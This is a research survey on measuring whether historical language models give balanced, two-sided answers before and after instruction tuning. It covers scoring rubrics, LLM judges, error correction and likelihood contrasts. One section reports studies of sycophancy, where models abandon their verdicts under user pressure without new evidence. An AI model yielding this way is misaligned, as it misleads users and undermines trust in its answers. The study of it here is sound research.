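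### A rubric for single answers

Scorers asked only "Is this answer balanced?" will each apply their own idea of balance. It is safer to have them record a few simpler facts about the answer and work out the label from those.

| What to record | How to record it | Needed for "balanced" |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Quote a sentence for each opposed answer to the question | At least two |
| Support | For each position, 0 if the text only mentions it, 1 if it gives one reason, 2 if it gives more | At least 1 on both sides |
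| Verdict | None, a verdict after both cases, or a rival case stated only to refute it | Any, but report it separately |

Asking scorers for a quotation helps with awkward cases such as the tuned talkie's reply about a second world war. To count that reply as balanced, a scorer would have to quote a sentence predicting war. The remark that a spark might fall at any moment would not qualify, because it only allows for the possibility.

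The verdict needs its own entry because a Victorian essayist could set out an opponent's reasons fully and then reject them. Requiring balanced answers to have no verdict would exclude much of this writing and favour a modern assistant's habit of declining to choose. B should include balanced answers that reach a verdict, and researchers can report the share of answers that are balanced and reach no verdict as a second, stricter rate. If tuning raises the stricter rate but not B, the model has learned to withhold its opinion more often, but not to present another side more often.

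Separate entries also show whether a result depends on how strict the rule is. When Luo and colleagues tested recall of historical events, the larger-dataset version of TypewriterLM scored 6.2 per cent and the History-LIMA version 3.6 per cent if an answer had to include the correct year. Under the more lenient rule, they scored 20.3 and 20.5 per cent.

### Counting turning phrases

The fastest way to look for balance is to count turning phrases, the expressions writers use to move to the other side of an argument. A program can search thousands of answers in seconds and gives the same count every time. The table shows the results for five invented answers to "Is the factory system a blessing?", using a modern and a period list of phrases. The modern list contains "however", "although" and "on the other hand". The period list contains "it may be objected", "it is urged", "it is answered"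 and "on both sides".

| Invented answer | Modern phrases | Period phrases | Result under the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is urged that it is a blessing, for it has cheapened cloth. It is answered that it is a curse, for it has taken the mother from the hearth." | 0 | 2 | Balanced, no verdict |
| "Sir John called it a blessing, since the mills feed ten thousand. Mr. Bell called it a curse, since children sleep at the loom." | 0 | 0 | Balanced, no verdict |
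| "It may be objected that the mill is a curse, for it ruins the health. The objection is idle. It is a blessing, for it doubles a man's wages." | 0 | 1 | Balanced, rival case refuted |
| "However, although some think otherwise, it is a blessing, for it has cheapened cloth." | 2 | 0 | Not balanced, no reason for the other side |
| "Much may be said on both sides." | 0 | 1 | Not balanced, no position stated |

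The modern list misses all three balanced answers and flags one that isn't balanced. The period list finds two of the three, but also flags the last answer, which makes no argument. These examples are chosen to show how the lists can fail, so they don't indicate how often the lists would fail.

The failures would probably not affect both checkpoints equally. A model tuned on modern responses may introduce the second side with "however", while its base model does so with reported speech or by naming the next speaker. A list of modern phrases would detect more of the tuned model's balance and produce a false difference between the models. Adding period phrases helps, especially if researchers collect them from passages that readers have coded as balanced and test the list on other passages. But no list of phrases would detect the balance in the second answer in the table, in which two named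 speakers simply disagree.

Scanning errors also make phrase counts less reliable. Luo and colleagues mention that TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produces the words "Digitized by Google". A model that has learned such debris may also write broken words, and a search for an exact phrase would miss any phrase containing them. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a listed phrase. Phrase counts therefore work best as a rough check on another method.

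### Human coders and LLM judges

Human coders can follow a reported debate or recognise irony, but they are slow. A study with 100 questions and 20 answers to each from each of two checkpoints has 4,000 answers in a single prompt format. At two minutes an answer, one coder would need about 133 hours. It is more practical for people to code a sample, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and for an LLM judge to score everything.

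A modern judge may read period prose less well than modern prose. Luo and colleagues found signs of this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 items as older prose about an earlier world, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent and GPT-1900's from 32.3 to 36.0, so the rewriting hadn't simply made the questions harder. Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the models people normally use as judges, and a larger model might lose less accuracy. Still, a modern judge would probably miss some arguments in period prose that it would notice in modern English.

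A judge may also reward polish. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two graders of political answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one was clearer and more persuasive. Claude gave the same pairs lower scores, apparently because it gave more weight to substance and presentation. GPT-5 also accepted some answers that merely acknowledged that the issue is complex and people disagree, much like the last answer in the table above. A judge that grades like Claude might therefore underrate a rambling base model, while one that grades like GPT-5 might overrate a tuned model that only mentions disagreement.

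Researchers can test for both problems before the main study. They could take 100 period passages that people have coded as balanced, correct the spelling, punctuation and scanning errors in a copy of each, and give the judge both versions. If the judge finds balance in 90 of the corrected passages but only 70 of the originals, rough text accounts for the difference of 20. A second set of copies in modern English would show how much the period style matters, as long as people check that the rewriting hasn't added or removed an argument.

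The judge should score one rubric entry at a time and quote the evidence for each label, so that a reader can quickly check a disputed one. It should also come from a different developer than any judge used in tuning. A Claude model is a poor choice for comparing talkie's two checkpoints because a Claude model was a judge in talkie's tuning.

Yakura and colleagues used a judge that split its scoring in a similar way in their experiment on views of past morals. It scored people's guesses about a model's opinion from 0 to 5. The range of possible scores depended on whether the guess took the same side as the model, and the score within that range depended on how closely the reasons matched. They calibrated the rubric against three human raters and report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their texts were only a sentence long,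 so judging the balance of a full essay is likely to be harder.

### How existing evaluations code balance

Several recent evaluations include something close to balanced framing, though each defines it for a different purpose. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), the one most closely concerned with history, tests whether modern models repeat political distortions of the past. It covers 500 disputed events, each with a factual account and a documented revisionist one, and uses 11 prompt formats, such as a plain question, a museum label or a debate argument.

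Three LLM judges first decide whether each answer is closer to the factual account. They then score the answers that fail this test from 1 (fully revisionist) to 4 (mostly factual). A score of 3 means false balance, in which the answer treats both accounts as equally valid or presents opposing views on request without concluding which is correct. An answer that gives both accounts but leans towards the facts passes the first stage and never scores 3, so the frequency of 3s would understate B. This score also treats balance as a fault, which makes sense for the denial of a massacre but not for a question of policy such as votes for women.

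The choice of judge can change which of two models appears more factual. When the prompts asked for the revisionist version, GPT-5-nano judged 95 per cent of Qwen3-32B's answers and 72 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's to be non-factual, a gap of 23 points. Gemma-3-27B, judging the same answers, put the rates at 80 and 90 per cent, a gap of about 9 points in the opposite direction. Ortu and colleagues note that under neutral prompts the judges mostly agreed on the ranking of the models, but they still disagreed about which of these two was more factual. At least one judge must have made different errors on the two models' answers. If this can happen with two modern models, it could easily happen with a historical base model and its tuned version.

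Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, one request is for an essay defending a Republican health policy and the other is for an essay defending a Democratic one. The main measure, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds the two answers similarly helpful. A model can therefore get a perfect score by writing two equally helpful partisan essays, neither of which is balanced.

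A second measure, opposing perspectives, is closer to balanced framing because it applies to single answers. It measures whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with "however" or "although". Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent on even-handedness but 46 per cent on opposing perspectives, and Llama 4 scored 66 and 31 per cent. Many of the prompts asked for a one-sided argument, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models would answer a neutral question.

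The grading instructions in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* show that the second measure mixes balance with hedging. The grader looks for caveats and statements of uncertainty as well as opposing arguments. It scores the answer from 1, a clear and confident argument, to 5, an answer so hedged that the author's position is hard to find. An answer passes if the grader gives scores of 4 and 5 a combined probability of more than half. A hedged answer with no opposing argument could therefore pass, while a confident summary of two opposing cases might fail. Researchers could also use the grader's probabilities, but they would need different instructions.

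The grading threshold also matters. Anthropic had to lower Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to compare its labels for opposing perspectives with GPT-5's, but made no adjustment for even-handedness or refusals. The models' overall scores for opposing perspectives also agreed less across graders than their scores on the other two measures, so balance within an answer seems harder to judge consistently.

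High agreement between judges can be misleading when most answers receive the same label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, and human graders agreed 85 per cent of the time in a similar test. But for the two models, Anthropic reports a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.55. The models' figures imply that two graders passing answers at random, at the same rates as the models, would have agreed about 82 per cent of the time. A historical base model that is rarely balanced would raise the same problem, because two judges who labelled almost everything "not balanced" would agree on nearly every answer.

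In October 2026 Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site found no published number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for that result. It ran its own test on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and an outside judge rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. A score of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 82 to 98 per cent. Neither test measures how often a single answer gives both sides.

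OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores every answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias. One of these, asymmetric coverage, is almost the opposite of balanced framing. It applies when an answer favours one perspective although several legitimate ones exist and the user hasn't asked for a single side.

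The word "legitimate" would be hard to apply to historical questions, because the judge has to decide which views deserve a hearing. A present-day judge may consider votes for women settled and see no asymmetry in an answer that only supports them, though a reader in 1910 would have noticed it at once. OpenAI's overall score also penalises a model for expressing political opinions as its own, which essayists of the period often did. Even the reference answers written to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. If that residual penalty depends on style, it won't cancel when researchers subtract one checkpoint's score from the other's.

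The simplest coding, and the closest to B, comes from a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots, which recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 93 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers contained both, compared with 57 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* gives 27 per cent for Grok and about 17 per cent for OpenAI's model. Modern assistants differ greatly in how often they give both sides, so the amount of balance that tuning adds to a historical model could depend on which assistant its developers used.

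The test was small, though. OpenAI's model gave a purely right-leaning answer once, or about 3 per cent of the time, so each chatbot probably answered around 30 questions. With 30 questions, the 57 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 18 points.

### Correcting for scoring errors

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a judge detects balance, using the labels of careful human coders who follow the rubric as the standard. Sensitivity is the share of balanced answers that the judge labels balanced, and specificity is the share of other answers that it labels not balanced.

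In an invented example, both checkpoints give balanced answers 30 per cent of the time, so D should be zero. The judge's specificity is 95 per cent for both, but its sensitivity is 60 per cent on the base model's prose and 90 per cent on the tuned model's. Out of 1,000 base answers, 300 are balanced and the judge finds 180 of them. It also wrongly labels 35 of the other 700 as balanced, which brings the base model's score to 21.5 per cent. For the tuned model, it finds 270 and adds the same 35, which makes 30.5 per cent. The scores therefore differ by 9 percentage points, even though the models are equally balanced.

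In general,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is 0.165 / 0.55 for the base model and 0.255 / 0.85 for the tuned model. Both equal 30 per cent, which removes the false difference between the models.

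The correction only works if researchers estimate the errors separately for each model, and one based on pooled errors can be more misleading than no correction. If researchers hand-coded only tuned answers and used 90 per cent sensitivity for both models, the base model's corrected rate would be 19.4 per cent and the gap would grow from 9 points to 10.6. Using the average sensitivity of 75 per cent would give corrected rates of 23.6 and 36.4 per cent and widen the gap further, to nearly 13 points.

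Coders need to read enough balanced answers to estimate sensitivity precisely. If they read 200 randomly chosen base answers and 60 are balanced, an estimated sensitivity of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. The corrected base rate could then be anywhere from 25 to 38 per cent, even before allowing for error in the other figures. If only 5 per cent of base answers were balanced, a sample of 200 would contain only about ten, far too few for a precise estimate.

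When balance is rare, it is more efficient to let the judge sort the answers first and then hand-code a random sample from each pile. In the example, coders would find that about 84 per cent of the base answers labelled balanced really were, as were about 15 per cent of the rest. The true rate is the average of these two shares, weighted by the size of each pile:

0.215 × 0.84 + 0.785 × 0.15 ≈ 0.30

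Coders can read as many answers from the smaller pile as they need without distorting the result. These shares depend on how common balance is, so researchers must estimate them again for each checkpoint and, ideally, for each prompt format. A judge that scores encyclopaedia entries accurately may score letters to an editor poorly.

Specificity can also differ between the models. If an essay reports an opponent's conclusion without the opponent's reasons, only to dismiss it, a judge might mistakenly count it as a second side. If this lowered specificity on the base model's text to 85 per cent, the base model's observed rate would be 28.5 per cent, only 2 points below the tuned model's. The two errors would nearly cancel, but only by chance, and they might not with a different set of questions.

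### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Researchers can write the answers themselves and measure the probability each model assigns to them, instead of judging generated answers. This works even when a base model rarely answers a question, because a language model assigns a probability to every token of a given text. It also removes the effects of sampling settings.

For each question, researchers write a balanced continuation and a one-sided one to follow the same prompt. For a continuation y with T tokens after a prompt s, the average log-probability per token is

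ℓ(model, y) = (1/T) × [log p(y₁ | s) + log p(y₂ | s, y₁) + … ]

with one term for each of the T tokens. The likelihood contrast is the difference between the two continuations, averaged over all the pairs:

C(model) = ℓ(model, balanced) − ℓ(model, one-sided)

The effect of tuning is then C(tuned) − C(base). Both checkpoints should receive the prompt in plain text. The following example is invented and uses natural logarithms.

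| | Balanced text | One-sided text | Contrast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −3.2 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| Tuned model | −3.4 | −3.6 | +0.2 |

The contrast rises by 0.4, which means that tuning made each token of the balanced text, on average, about 1.5 times as probable relative to the one-sided text (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). But the balanced text is less probable in the tuned model than in the base model, so someone who looked only at that column would conclude that tuning had made the model less inclined to balance.

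Real historical models show why the one-sided comparison is necessary. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising several models found short descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = total negative log-likelihood / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

The negative log-likelihood is in natural-log units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. A higher figure means the model assigns the text a lower probability. Counting bytes instead of tokens makes talkie and TypewriterLM comparable, because they divide words into tokens differently. The table gives the averages for events before each model's cutoff.

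| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (History-SelfInstruct) | 1.235 | 1.227 |
| TypewriterLM (History-LIMA) | 1.235 | 1.958 |
| talkie | 1.138 | 1.320 |

Tuning on History-SelfInstruct hardly changed the figure, while tuning the same base model on History-LIMA raised it by 59 per cent. The History-LIMA model still recalled events more than three times as often as the base model under the lenient criterion, so it hadn't lost its historical knowledge. Fifteen passes over about 1,000 examples probably made text like those examples more probable and other prose less so. A balanced passage on free trade would very likely become less probable too, regardless of how the tuning affected balance.

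Subtracting the loss on the one-sided text cancels an increase that is the same for both texts, but not one that is proportional to each text's loss. For example, loss on events after the cutoff was 0.369 bits per byte higher than on earlier events in the TypewriterLM base model, and 0.582 higher in the History-LIMA version, but the ratio of later to earlier loss was 1.30 in both. The gap grew because loss rose by about the same proportion for both groups of events, so the model had not become relatively worse at predicting the later ones.

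A likelihood contrast could grow in the same way. If the base model's contrast were −0.2 and tuning multiplied every log-probability by 1.59, the contrast would become about −0.32 without any change in the model's relative preference. Scaling alone can't turn a negative contrast positive, so a change of sign is stronger evidence than a change of size. Researchers should also report the ratio of the two log-probabilities and include control pairs that differ in something unrelated to balance, such as whether a recipe uses butter or lard. If tuning also increases the contrasts for those pairs, part of the change in the balance contrast is unrelated to balance.

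### What written pairs can establish

The base talkie's scores depend on whether a continuation fits its prompt. Yakura and colleagues used the model to score continuations of 12 unfinished sentences, then scored them again attached to the wrong sentences. The average negative log-likelihood rose from 4.605 to 5.373 per token, so a typical token became a little less than half as probable. This is a useful sanity check, but an easy one. A continuation about birth control is obviously wrong for a sentence about public relief, whereas a balanced answer and a one-sided answer can both fit the question perfectly.

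Style can also have a large effect on the probability a model assigns to a text. In the same study, talkie's base model assigned higher probability to guesses by people who had talked to talkie than to guesses by people who had talked to GPT-5.5. The average negative log-likelihoods of each person's best attempts were 3.631 and 4.103, and that gap of 0.47 is more than half the effect of attaching a continuation to the wrong sentence. Yet by a separate measure of similarity in meaning, the talkie group's guesses were further from the right answer than the GPT-5.5 group's. Across all attempts, more probable guesses had only a weak tendency to get higher scores from the judge, with a correlation of −0.112 between score and negative log-likelihood.

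Yakura and colleagues caution that they used the base talkie as a common yardstick, and that its likelihoods don't show how well people predicted the tuned talkie or GPT-5.5. Their results are a reason for a study of balance to match its written pairs closely in style. A balanced text usually contains more contrasting words and more reported opinion than a one-sided text, and a modern writer may imitate one kind better than the other. A change in the contrast could then reflect the likelihoods the model assigns to particular wording rather than balance.

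Reusing the same sentences in both roles can reduce this problem. In this invented example, each row begins with an argument about votes for women, and the model scores only the sentence that follows.

| First sentence | "Women have sat on school boards, and done the work well." | "Most women do not ask for the vote, and would not use it." |
|---|---|---|
| "Women pay taxes, and should have a voice in spending them." | One-sided | Balanced |
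| "The vote rests on the duty of defence, which women do not bear." | Balanced | One-sided |

Each sentence along the top appears once in a balanced text and once in a one-sided text, so its length and vocabulary affect both sides of the contrast equally. So does any general preference the model has for one side of the suffrage question. The contrast therefore mainly measures how strongly the model expects an argument to be followed by one from the opposite side. Some sentences will still fit together better because of their subject matter, so the study needs many sets. The example leaves out "but" and "moreover", which would signal whether the next sentence opposes or supports the previous one. A second version could include them to measure their effect.

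Even a carefully designed contrast doesn't show how often a model gives balanced answers. A model can assign the balanced text a higher probability in every pair yet never write anything like it, because it normally answers with a joke, a list of dates or another question. The benchmark by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues revealed a similar mismatch between what talkie's base model recognises and what it writes. The likelihood contrast is most useful when compared with B for the same questions. If B rises sharply after tuning while the contrast stays about the same, the base model may already have assigned the second side a high probability without writing it, which would point to elicitation.

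## What have comparisons of base and tuned models found so far?

No published study appears to have measured balanced framing in the base and tuned versions of a historical model. Researchers have compared such pairs on knowledge and period style. Yakura and colleagues studied the closest subject. They collected talkie's verdicts on disputed moral questions and allowed "neither" as an answer, but they compared talkie with GPT-5.5 rather than with its own base model. Most of the evidence on how tuning changes opinions comes from modern models, whose developers have released many more checkpoints.

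### Recall before and after tuning

Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events for their recall test from Wikipedia's century timelines. They dropped those whose description contained a year, then kept the 1,744 that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern model, could explain and date correctly. They gave every historical model the same prompt, which described an event and asked the model to explain and date it. Because Gemini both filtered the events and judged the replies, the test favours events that a modern model knows.

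A reply passed the lenient test if it gave accurate detail, and passed the strict test if it also gave the correct year. The table shows strict recall for events before each model's cutoff. The last two columns give the approximate share of lenient passes that also passed the strict test.

| Model | Events | Base, strict (%) | Tuned, strict (%) | Base, share also strict (%) | Tuned, share also strict (%) |
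|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 719 | 2.9 | 34.5 | 33 | 65 |
| TypewriterLM (History-SelfInstruct) | 576 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 15 | 31 |
| TypewriterLM (History-LIMA) | 576 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 15 | 18 |

Talkie's strict recall rose twelvefold after instruction tuning. The tuned model passed even the lenient test for fewer than 1 per cent of events after its cutoff, so the judge wasn't simply passing answers because they sounded confident. As with lenient recall, much of the gap probably arises because tuning makes information already in the base model easier to elicit.

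In the last two columns, tuning appears to have two different effects. The History-LIMA version gave accurate details far more often than its base model, but when it did, it was hardly more likely to add the correct year. The History-SelfInstruct version was about twice as likely to add it. The comparison is rough because the base figure is based on only about five strict passes. Still, tuning could affect balance in similarly different ways. One kind might make a model answer more questions, while another might make each answer more complete, for example by adding a second side.

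Part of the gap may also come from the prompt format. Luo and colleagues gave every model the same wording, but they do not state whether they put it in a chat template for the tuned models or which sampling settings they used. They trained both tuned versions of TypewriterLM with the special tokens of ChatML, a common chat template. If they also used those tokens in the test, the rise from 0.9 to 6.2 per cent combines the effects of tuning and the template.

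A second test of talkie found a much smaller gain, so a large gain on one kind of question does not reliably predict the gain on another. When Underwood and colleagues had both checkpoints write answers to questions of knowledge and inference, the base model scored 20.3 per cent and the tuned model 22.6. On tasks that required filling in a missing phrase or sentence, the scores were 1.5 and 6.3. These prompts were more complicated than the recall question because each first described a date and often a type of author. Underwood and colleagues think talkie's tuning did not prepare it well for such tasks.

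### From facts to framing

The recall results suggest that gains in factual recall are mostly elicitation, but they are weaker evidence that a large rise in balanced framing is too.

TypewriterLM's small tuning dataset is unlikely to have taught the model many facts, but it could easily have taught it the habit of presenting two sides. A thousand tuning examples about other subjects can't teach a model when a particular treaty was signed, so if it gives the right year after tuning, it almost certainly learned the year in pretraining. But a model that has seen a few hundred answers of the form "its friends urge this, its opponents reply that" could apply the pattern to any dispute.

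The arguments inside the layout are more like facts. For a model to write that the vote rests on the duty of defence, that argument must have appeared in its training data, most likely in the pretraining corpus if the model was tuned on a small set of period passages. Tuning can therefore teach the arrangement of a balanced answer while only eliciting arguments the model had already learned. One way to separate the two effects is to ask the base model for each side alone, for example by having it continue "The opponents of the measure urge that". If it gives good reasons for both sides in separate answers but rarely puts them together, tuning probably changed how the arguments are arranged, not which arguments the model can produce.

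Luo and colleagues could also ask questions about events after the cutoff, which an uncontaminated model should fail. A study of balance would have no such questions. The nearest equivalent would be questions that nobody disputed, such as whether a cook should wash her hands. If the tuned model presents two sides to those as well, it has learned a two-sided format that it applies regardless of the subject.

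Style scores offer some evidence that tuning changed talkie's prose very little. Underwood and colleagues trained a classifier to tell authentic historical passages from machine-written imitations, and it scored the two talkie checkpoints almost identically, at 32.6 and 32.1 out of 100. So a Claude judge can influence training without making the prose look more artificial, at least to this classifier. This is only weak evidence that the framing stayed the same, because a model can arrange convincing period sentences into a modern kind of survey.

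### A detailed study of when a habit forms

The most thorough comparison of checkpoints is about sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who offers no new evidence. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 modern lineages, each of them one model's path from pretraining to release.

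Each trial began with a short first-person account of something the narrator did. In one, the narrator put peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. A user asked whether this was morally wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, and ran each of 240 accounts once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable". The user then stated an opinion, challenged the answer without giving an opinion (for example, "Are you sure?"), or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. Huang and Cai measured the probabilities the model gave to the two verdicts in its next answer.

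Several features of this design deal with problems that a historical base model would also pose:

- Planting the first verdict meant that every checkpoint started from the same position, including those that would not have given a verdict unprompted.
- Role tags let base models read the exchange. Huang and Cai repeated many of the measurements in the models' chat templates.
- The neutral remark showed how often a model changed its verdict for no reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so with an average probability of 0.46. Huang and Cai subtracted this rate from the rate under pressure.
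- A comprehension screen checked whether a checkpoint could tell plainly wrong actions from acceptable ones in 102 other stories. Huang and Cai marked the checkpoints that failed, so that readers would not mistake confusion for a willingness to yield.

In most lineages, the models already yielded to users before tuning. Tuning raised the average rate of yielding in some lineages and lowered it in others, with a median change of 11 percentage points. Of two models tuned from the OLMo 3 7B base, the chat version became less likely to abandon its verdict, while the version trained to reason at length became more likely to.

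This result is weak evidence that a historical model's balance also comes mostly from pretraining, because the pretraining of modern models often includes instructions and chatbot text. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers added data containing instructions to a late stage of pretraining. The released "base" model had therefore already had some of the training that a comparison with the tuned model is supposed to isolate. Apertus, a Swiss model, also had some instruction-style sources in its pretraining, but an opposing opinion had little effect until supervised fine-tuning, which raised the effect from 0.10 to 0.27. A training set limited to text from before 1931 contains no chatbot conversations unless some leaked in, so a base model trained on it should be a cleaner control than most modern base models.

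Who wrote the answer being challenged also matters. Huang and Cai note that *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that base models seldom gave up their own correct answers after a bare challenge, while tuned models did. A model may defend its own answer more firmly than one that researchers wrote for it. Similarly, a study that supplied the first argument of each answer and counted how often the model went on to give the other side could get a different result from one that let the models answer freely.

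### The same average on different questions

Huang and Cai also recorded how much each model yielded on each account. They tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern of yielding predicted the released model's, after adjusting for how the earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure. A score of 0 means the earlier pattern did not improve the prediction, and a score of 1 means it removed all the remaining error.

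The base models had a median score of 0.03, so the accounts on which they gave way most were almost no help in predicting where the released models would give way most. Checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning scored between 0.39 and 0.89 in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, and most checkpoints after DPO scored higher. The pattern was also specific to each model's tuning. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint after DPO removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, while another model tuned from the same base removed 19 per cent.

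Two models tuned from the same base can respond very differently to an opposing opinion. In the peanut story, such an opinion raised the probability that Hermes 3 would abandon its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own tuned model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

The exceptions were five versions of OLMo 3 7B that skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. The base model predicted their patterns much better, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. Talkie and TypewriterLM both had supervised fine-tuning, so the models that also had it are the closer comparison, although TypewriterLM's tuning was light and may have left more of its base model's pattern in place.

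If balance behaves like sycophancy, D could be close to zero even if tuning changed the model's answers to almost every question. The following invented figures give the percentage of balanced answers to four questions.

| Question | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should women have the vote? | 60 | 10 | −50 |
| Is free trade a benefit? | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Should Ireland have Home Rule? | 50 | 20 | −30 |
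| Should vivisection be lawful? | 10 | 60 | +50 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Tuning left the average balance unchanged, so reporting only the averages would hide its effect. A study that asked only about free trade and vivisection would find that tuning added 40 points, while one that asked only the other two questions would find that it removed 40. Studies should therefore report the average balance and its pattern across questions separately. A simple measure of how much the pattern changed is the average size of the changes, ignoring their signs, which here is 40 points.

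Some of that measure will always be noise. In this example, with 20 answers per question from each model, chance alone would produce an average change of about 11 points even if both models had the base model's rates. Huang and Cai checked whether their patterns were real by reversing the order of the two answer options and seeing whether the same accounts stood out. They also found that patterns can depend on the format. Role tags and chat templates gave similar patterns in 11 of 17 released models, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.96, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.54 in the other six. The questions on which a historical model seems most balanced under role tags may therefore differ from those on which historians find it balanced in a chat window.

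Because each model's own tuning matters, one tuned version of talkie may not be a good substitute for another. Talkie-box and the official tuned model share a base, but they could be balanced on different questions even if their average balance were the same.

### Opinions and values through the stages of tuning

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to balanced framing in *Value Drifts*. They tuned four modern base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and tested them repeatedly during tuning with 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as abortion and immigration. They drew five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. They added the word "Response" after the question to help the base models.

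The choice of tuning data made a large difference. Bhatia and colleagues tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and another on Alpaca, which consists of synthetic tasks and responses. On immigration, tuning on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, since about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

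This is good evidence that a model can pick up a neutral manner from the responses it imitates, even when nobody chose those responses for their neutrality. The rise on WildChat was essentially complete after 9 per cent of the training steps, or about 69,000 examples, fewer than the 287,860 in History-SelfInstruct. The closest parallels among historical models are GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox, which imitated modern responses.

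Neutral answers are often not balanced, though. Bhatia and colleagues classed 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62 per cent were refusals to take a position and 38 per cent were balanced discussion. If the Llama model learned the two kinds in those proportions, which they did not test, only about 14 of the 38 points would be added balance. The mix might differ in a historical model. Llama's pretraining data probably included some chatbot refusals, which tuning could bring out, whereas a model trained only on text up to 1913 would have to learn this kind of refusal from the tuning examples.

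Preference optimisation had less effect on the stances in this study. With a standard preference dataset, the probability of a neutral answer on three subjects fell by 0.05 to 0.24, depending on the subject and the training method. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems to understate the larger ones. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, because in most pairs the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mainly in style. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides and rewarded the supportive answer, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53.

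*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found the main change at a different stage. It tracked a bias towards harmless options through the tuning of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at DPO. A related reasoning model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same sequence of stages without acquiring the bias. This may be because its preference data contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct model's data ranked chat responses.

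*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that the measured proportion of bias in OLMo 3 7B rose at each of three tuning stages. It roughly doubled to 35.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 46.2 per cent after DPO and 51.5 per cent after reinforcement learning.

These findings are compatible if the effect of a training stage depends on whether its data reward the behaviour. Claude ranked talkie's chat responses, so talkie's DPO stage is more like that of the OLMo chat model than that of the reasoning model. Whether the ranking added balance depends on how often talkie's competing answers differed in balance, and on which ones Claude preferred when they did. TypewriterLM had no such stage, so any balance it gained came from its fine-tuning examples. Luo and colleagues have released those examples, so researchers could score them for balance much as Bhatia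 and colleagues scored WildChat.

### When incoherence looks like moderation

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political positions of models with those in their training texts. The researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare. They presented each statement in six wordings and with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the results into a score for each of eight policy areas, from −1 for consistent opposition to +1 for consistent support.

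All the OLMo 3 checkpoints leaned the same way on these policies, but the base model's leanings were weaker. Ceron and colleagues attribute the weak signal to the base model's inability to follow the instructions, a problem also found in earlier research. On their scale, a model that agrees and disagrees at random scores close to zero, as does one with mixed views, so the weaker leanings are not enough to conclude that the base model was moderate and that tuning made it more opinionated.

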